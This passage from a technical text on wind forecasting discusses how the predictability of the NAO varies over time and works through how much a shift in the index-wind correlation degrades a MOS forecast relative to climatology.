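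Predictability can also vary between periods. Walz and colleagues cite hindcasts covering about a century in which the skill of NAO forecasts varied greatly. They also describe a study in which the predicted and observed numbers of winter windstorms correlated significantly over large parts of the Atlantic for 1992 to 2011, but less so for 1983 to 2011. Sampling error alone could produce such a difference, and it is hard to distinguish from a real change in predictability with records this short.

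An operator would have the same difficulty at a single site. Suppose the correlation between an index and the wind fell from 0.66 in one 30-year period to 0.40 in the next. The drop would be only about 1.4 standard errors, so a test would fail to detect it more often than not.

Fortunately, a moderate change does limited damage. Let the old correlation between flow and wind be $\rho_1$ and the new one $\rho_2$, while the flow forecast keeps its correlation of $r$. A forecaster who continues to use the old MOS slope has a squared error, relative to climatology, of

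$$1 + \rho_1^2 r^2 - 2\rho_1\rho_2 r^2 .$$

This error exceeds 1 only if $\rho_2$ is less than half of $\rho_1$. With $r = 0.5$, a fall from $\rho_1 = 0.66$ to $\rho_2 = 0.40$ raises the error from 0.89 to 0.98. The forecast still beats climatology, but by 2% instead of 11%, and refitting the slope would recover only another 2%.
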